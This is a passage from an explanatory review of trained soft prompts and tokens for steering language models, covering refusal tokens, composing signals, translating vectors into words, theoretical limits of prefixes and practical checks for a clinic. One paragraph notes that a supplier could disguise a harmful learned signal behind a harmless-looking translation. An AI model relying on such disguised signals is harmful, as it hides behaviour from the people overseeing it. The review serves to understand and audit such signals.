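examples, where C(K, r) is the number of ways to choose r categories from K. If the five single categories have 100 examples of refusals each, the ten pairs share another 500 and get 50 each.

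This keeps training manageable, but it leaves fewer examples for each combination as categories are added. With 20 categories, 4,845 possible sets of four would share about 2,000 examples. Most sets would never appear in training, so the method would depend on the tokens working in combinations they were not trained on. Peng and colleagues did not test that many categories.

The loss depends on whether the request falls into an active category. If it does, the model learns to give a fixed refusal. If it doesn't, training combines the ordinary text-prediction loss with

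KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x, z_S) )

where z_S stands for the tokens of the active set S. This term keeps the model's answers to acceptable requests close to what they would have been without any tokens.

### What the refusal tests show

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first figure in each cell is the share of forbidden requests the model refused, and the second is the share of acceptable requests it refused.

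| Active categories | Written prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | Two tokens per category | Five tokens per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% / 10.2% | 99.4% / 7.3% | 99.8% / 7.1% | 99.8% / 4.3% |
| 2 | 62.0% / 13.6% | 99.5% / 6.6% | 99.6% / 7.5% | 99.8% / 4.3% |
| 3 | 51.7% / 11.2% | 98.3% / 6.3% | 99.8% / 6.2% | 100.0% / 2.0% |
| 4 | 44.5% / 13.9% | 98.9% / 6.1% | 100.0% / 5.9% | 100.0% / 1.8% |

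The pass rate under the written prompt fell from 76.7% to 44.5% because each rule became less effective as others were added, not because each response had to satisfy more rules at once. A request about betting, for example, tests only the rule on betting.

Most of the gap comes from training the model on these refusals rather than only describing them in a prompt, since ordinary fine-tuning also refused more than 98% of forbidden requests. The paper does not include the direct test of words against tokens, which would be to fine-tune the model with the written rules in its prompt. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the tokens reduce mistaken refusals and make it possible to switch categories on and off. The fine-tuned model would apparently need a separate LoRA for each set of categories.

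Mistaken refusals also became rarer as more categories were active. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on richer combinations helps the model distinguish what to refuse from what to answer. The mix of acceptable requests may be a simpler explanation. When four of the five categories are forbidden, these requests come from the one remaining category and the unrelated set, and unrelated requests are easier to recognise as harmless.

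The tokens had to be trained together. When the researchers trained each category's tokens separately, correct refusals apparently fell to about half with two active categories and a third with three. We would expect these rates if only one category's tokens worked, and the paper reports that one token could dominate while others were suppressed.

A developer can still add categories later. The researchers started with two categories, then learned tokens for one or two more while keeping the existing tokens fixed. The rate of correct refusals stayed above 99%.

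Refusals are an easy case for combination, however, because all the tokens are meant to produce the same response, and usually only one of them applies to a given request. A short, plain reply in Spanish that names the guideline has to satisfy four different signals at once. MOSAIC's near-perfect scores therefore provide little evidence of whether its method would help with such replies.

### More than four signals

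Neither method was tested with more than four signals at once. The closest evidence on larger numbers comes from work on documents. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) compressed each of 20 patient records into a "cartridge", a set of trained vectors that a frozen model can read in place of the text. They then asked five-option multiple-choice questions.

When the researchers trained the cartridges separately, Qwen3-8B answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20. That was worse than the 37.5% it scored with no record at all. When the researchers instead trained the cartridges with any number of the 20 loaded together, accuracy with all 20 was 77.8%, and shuffling them made no difference. When they loaded at most ten at a time during training, accuracy with all 20 was only 56.4%. Like the trained "and", the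 cartridges worked much less well in combinations larger than those used in training.

Duplicate start-of-text markers may cause some of the interference. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) combined eight separately trained cartridges for Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell by 26 points. Each cartridge included its own marker, though a model's input normally contains only one. Removing the duplicates recovered about half the loss. Mixing material from other records into each cartridge's training did not help, but that is different from loading the other cartridges themselves, as Hardalov and colleagues did.

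Results on documents also may not fully carry over to preferences. To answer a question about one patient, the model has to find one cartridge and ignore the rest, but a clinic's preferences may all apply to the same reply.

### What the tokens save

Learned tokens save the most space when they replace long text. In the MOSAIC experiments, the written prompt took about 100 tokens per category, judging by the sizes given in the paper, and the learned version took five. Four active categories therefore need about 400 tokens of written prompt or 20 learned tokens. Behaviour-equivalent tokens save more because they replaced prompts averaging about 337 tokens in one task and 1,584 in the other. They cut the wait for the first word of a reply by 10% to 23% in the task with shorter prompts and by 28% to 59% in the task with longer ones.

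The instructions in the "and" experiments were already short ("Answer in German" is only a few tokens), so replacing one with a vector and an "and" barely shortens the input. The best-performing version uses both the instruction and the vector, which makes the input longer.

The savings also begin only after someone has decided what to ask for. Radevski and colleagues need a written instruction to train each token, and Peng and colleagues need a named category and requests sorted into it. Neither method can produce a token for a preference that nobody has noticed, whereas MEET's signals required only the raters' choices.

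Conflicts between preferences also remain untested. Radevski and colleagues combined behaviours from different groups, such as a language with a length, but never combined two lengths. Their "and" does not weight the preferences it joins, so a patient cannot tell the model to be mostly brief but fairly thorough.

All these experiments used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and behaviours that are easy to define. The best larger models of 2026 can already follow several written rules at once, so tokens have less to improve when there are only two or three preferences. Tokens would be more useful with a dozen preferences, and for qualities such as tone that a program cannot check, but nobody has yet tested either method in those cases.

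## Checking a signal that people cannot read

A nurse at the clinic can read the written prompt "Use plain words", object that patients still need the exact names of their medicines, and add that exception herself. If the clinic switches to another model, she can paste the prompt into it. A soft prompt of 50 vectors for GPT-Neo 1.3B would consist of 102,400 numbers. She could not tell which of them to change, and revising the prompt would take new training data and another round of training.

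Learned signals would be easier to trust if people could translate them back into words. Researchers have tried looking up the words closest to each learned vector and asking the model what the vectors mean.

### Looking up the nearest words

The simplest translation replaces each learned vector with the vocabulary token whose own vector is most similar. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the resulting text can be trusted. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, while pulling the vectors towards a text chosen in advance. Training minimised

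ℓ(p) + γ · distance(p, text)

where ℓ(p) is the ordinary loss of soft prompt p on the task and γ sets the strength of the pull. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

On four of the five tasks, the translated prompts overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more on average, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less. One soft prompt translated into a line of computer code for keeping a number within a range, yet the model using it rated film reviews as well as usual. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% whether the vectors were pulled towards a correct description of the task or towards other text.

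This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest word, and two of them can have very different effects after passing through many layers. The problem was worse in larger models. On film reviews, the pull reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by only 0.2% in the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues' result shows that a supplier could disguise a harmful signal by giving it a harmless translation. They deliberately searched for misleading vectors, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces them.

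After ordinary training, the word nearest to a vector is often just the word it started from. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports that 84% to 100% of the vectors in soft prompts for six models were still nearest to their starting word, although in five of the models the vectors had moved far away from it. MEET's soft prompts started from "good" and "bad", so they might still translate as "good" and "bad" whatever they had learned.

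The same caution applies to the tokens that Radevski and colleagues trained. In Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B, the token for French lay closest to the word "French", and tokens for length lay closest to numbers such as "50". But each of these tokens had started as the average of the words in its instruction. The trained "and" token, which started at zero, had no meaningful neighbours. Its cosine similarity to the nearest words was 0.09 to 0.10, about the level expected by chance, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the language tokens.

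Radevski and colleagues see this distance as support for their view that the token learned a separate function, which is to combine behaviours. The distance makes it unlikely that the token is a copy of the ordinary word "and", but the evidence for what the token does comes from the joint pass rates.

### Asking the model what a signal means

A model can sometimes describe a learned signal directly. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and kept the rest of the model frozen. Each new word stood for one quality, such as brevity or flattery. The model learned each word from 2,100 examples in which the request ended with "Give me a [new word] answer".

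The researchers then asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what characterises the responses it stands for. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a written prompt. Separately, they asked Gemma for one-word synonyms.

To test a description, they put it in the request in place of the new word and measured how much of the trained behaviour came back:

share of the gap closed = (s − s_base) / (s_train − s_base)

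Here s is the score of the replies under the description, s_base is the score with no signal, and s_train is the score of the training examples. When measuring brevity, the score is the number of words.

| Trained quality | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
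| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

For most qualities, Gemma's long descriptions of the words worked almost as well as the words themselves, although nobody had trained it to write them. It described the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is close. The clear failure was its description of the word that made the model say "like" more often.

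The synonyms did much worse, and the starting word again seems partly responsible. The vector for short replies started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The vector for using "like" started from "single", and Gemma gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

A high score also doesn't make a description accurate. The long description for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with random words, misspell things or refuse to engage. It scored 127% because a judge rated only how wrong the answers were, not whether they were wrong in the same way as the training examples. A clinic that used this test on its "short" token would learn whether the description shortens replies, but not whether the token does something else that the description leaves out.

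Later work has found that asking a model to describe a soft prompt in words is useful but unreliable. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the model often gives a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeats the question. Building the description sentence by sentence from many candidates made the method more reliable.

The signal may also contribute little to a plausible description. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested image-processing models for this by generating descriptions with and without the soft prompt. The soft prompt improved the descriptions' usefulness by only 0.3 points on average, but by 4.1 points for aerial photographs, which the original model handled badly.

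In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text. When used as prompts, the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

Some signals may be almost impossible to put into words. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* studied a soft prompt of 256 vectors that made one version of a model imitate a version with further training in maths. By comparing the models' predictions word by word, the researchers found that the soft prompt worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. But written instructions to check and verify its work closed at most 2.1% of the gap between the two versions. The researchers conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words. That conclusion is too strong, since a better text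 might exist, but the result shows that an accurate summary of a signal's effect can be a poor replacement for the signal.

### Finding an accidental pattern

People may be able to find a fault in a signal by reading a description of it, even if the description cannot replace the signal. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used a model to describe soft prompts in words. They ran the model on a soft prompt, copied the model's internal state into a second text that listed descriptions of other tasks, and let the model continue the list. For prompts that classified reviews, news and opinions, the descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks.

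Another test used soft prompts trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset contains known shortcuts, because certain words tend to appear with certain answers. When a soft prompt's description mentioned these words, the model also tended to rely on the shortcut.

The clinic could use this method to check whether its "short" signal also produces brusque text. However, Ramati and colleagues knew which words to search for in the descriptions because they had a published list of shortcuts. The clinic would have to suspect brusqueness already, or read the descriptions without looking for a particular shortcut.

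### What a prefix can change

There is also a theoretical limit on what such signals can do. In each layer, a model updates the vector at position i by drawing on other positions. Let a_ij be the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and v_j the information it takes from there. The output is the weighted average t_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when someone puts a learned vector s in front of the message. If s takes a share α_i of the attention, then

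a′_ij = (1 − α_i) · a_ij

t′_i = (1 − α_i) · t_i + α_i · v_s

The prefix shrinks each message word's share of attention by the same factor. If a layer gives "arm" three times as much attention as "breakfast" when it processes "aches", it will still do so with any prefix. The prefix can only add v_s, which always points in the same direction, though the message affects how much of it the layer adds. A longer prefix offers more directions, but it doesn't change the ratios either.

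Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in very small models. One had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a learned prefix scored 0%. Another had learned four tasks and chose among them at random, but prefixes selected the desired task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two skills the model already had, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but a prefix could not teach it to count how often each number occurred. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned that counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

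The proof covers a single layer whose other inputs stay the same. In a deep model, the prefix changes the first layer's output, so it can alter attention in the next layer. Petrov and colleagues argue that these indirect changes are still more restricted than changes to the weights, but they leave open how far this applies to large models.

The proof also assumes that the vectors come before the message, so it may not hold for soft prompts placed after the message, where Radevski and colleagues put theirs. It does not apply to MEET's second step, which changes the model's weights.

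Written prompts face the same limit, because any sequence of words is also a sequence of vectors. The result is therefore a reason to consider LoRA when the model lacks a skill, but not to prefer written prompts to soft prompts. The model already has the skills for most of what the clinic wants, such as brevity.

### Results that qualify the limit

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that learned prefixes change attention patterns considerably in modern deep models, yet still perform worse than LoRA. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also applies the limit only to a single layer. Wang and colleagues attribute the prefixes' weaker performance to the trade-off in the second formula above. A long prefix takes so much attention that the message may have too little effect, while a long message leaves the prefix with little influence.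 If they are right, the clinic's signal could be too strong for a one-line question and weaken during a long conversation.

Other researchers have proved that prefixes are powerful in principle. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, describes a proof, presented without experiments, that a prefix and one attention head can approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a very wide class of functions if it gets the right soft prompt. Their prompt makes the layer behave like a classical statistical method that averages stored answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs most resemble the new one.

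These proofs are consistent with the work of Petrov and colleagues, who note that a soft prompt can get around the limit by working as a lookup table. They add that models trained on ordinary text do not behave this way, and that anyone with a table of all the right answers would not need to train anything. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had already proved universality and given cases where a fixed, pretrained model cannot learn a task from a soft prompt.

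Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, offer a more practical test. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. A soft prompt of six learned vectors then made the networks predict one particular coin as well as possible, which no sequence of six ordinary tokens could do. But when the flips could come from either of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, soft prompts could not fully adapt the networks, and the weights had to be changed. The clinic might run into a similar limit if it wanted a single signal to make the assistant work out which of two styles each patient prefers.

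Written prompts have some limits that soft prompts do not share. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for some sets of questions, no fixed model can produce every possible set of answers using written prompts of manageable length. In suitable models, soft prompts can store any finite set of answers. The theorem concerns arbitrary answers, though, and a clinic's answers follow patterns the model largely knows.

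### Moving a signal to another model

A learned vector is specific to the model it was trained with. A vector of 2,048 numbers doesn't fit a model whose token vectors have 4,096. Even if the sizes match, a direction that means "brief" in one model may mean something else in another. After an update to the same model, an old vector will usually still load, but it isn't guaranteed to work as it did with the old weights.

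The clinic can move a description or the training material to another model. Hewitt and colleagues found an example of a description that transfers. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word it had been trained to associate with single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. This was an informal test of one English word, and the trained vector itself was not moved out of Gemma.

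Training a replacement is more dependable. If a clinic had compressed a written prompt into a behaviour-equivalent token, it would need that prompt and a set of patients' questions to train a new one. A new MEET signal would require the nurses' choices again, so the clinic should keep them.

Written prompts are easier to move between models, but their effects also change. In the tests by Radevski and colleagues, written instructions for unseen sets of three behaviours succeeded more than twice as often on Qwen3-4B as on Gemma3-4B. A clinic has to retest its prompt after the model is switched or updated, even though the wording is the same.

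### What a readable prompt hides

People can read a prompt without knowing how the model will interpret it. The synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues tested on Gemma are ordinary English words, but some had effects that few readers would guess. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short replies, cutting about 190 words from an average of 787. "Exact" cut about 250 words and "precise" about 335. "Detailed" did not lengthen replies, and "lengthy" added only about 95 words. A clinic that asked this model for accurate replies would also get much shorter ones, even though the prompt didn't mention length.

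These figures come from one small model and 100 test questions, but they fit the inoculation experiments, where changing a single word could greatly weaken an instruction. Radevski and colleagues cite two 2025 studies for the claim that prompts with the same meaning can produce inconsistent behaviour. A learned token has only one form, so rewording cannot weaken it.

Being able to read a prompt is therefore a more limited advantage than it first appears. A nurse who reads the prompt can see what its author intended and disagree with it, but she has to test the prompt to find out how it affects the model, as she would with a vector.

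### Checks for the clinic

Suppose the clinic has one token each for short replies, plain words, the name of the guideline and Spanish, plus a good and a bad signal trained on the nurses' choices. It sets aside 200 patients' messages not used in training, 40 of which describe emergencies. For each reply, it records the length and language, and whether the reply uses plain words, names the guideline, sounds brusque and, in an emergency, gives a referral. With 200 messages, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the clinic should ignore small differences.

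1. Swap the signals. The same messages should get clearly different replies under the good signal and the bad one. If they don't, the signals control little, however good the replies are. Replacing the "short" token with the "plain words" token should change length and vocabulary but leave emergency referrals alone.

2. Remove the signals. Replies without any signal give the baseline for measuring each effect. The clinic should also try random vectors of the same size, in case any unfamiliar input shortens the replies.

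3. Ask unrelated questions, such as when the clinic opens or what 15% of 80 is. A token for plain words should not change the sum. It is also worth repeating some messages at the end of a long conversation, where the signal may have faded.

4. Reorder the signals. The clinic should try all 24 orders of its four tokens and look at the worst result as well as the average, since the tokens of Radevski and colleagues were very sensitive to order in sets of four. If the clinic uses written instructions, it should try several phrasings of each as well.

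5. Compare the model's description of each token with the token's effects. The clinic asks the model what the token means, using the same form of request as in training, and then runs the messages with the description in place of the token. Suppose replies average 180 words with no signal, 80 with the "short" token and 90 with its description. The description closes 90% of the gap that the token closes, which looks like a success. But if the assistant refers all 40 emergencies under the description and only 34 under the token, the token has learned something that the description leaves out, and the clinic should not use it.
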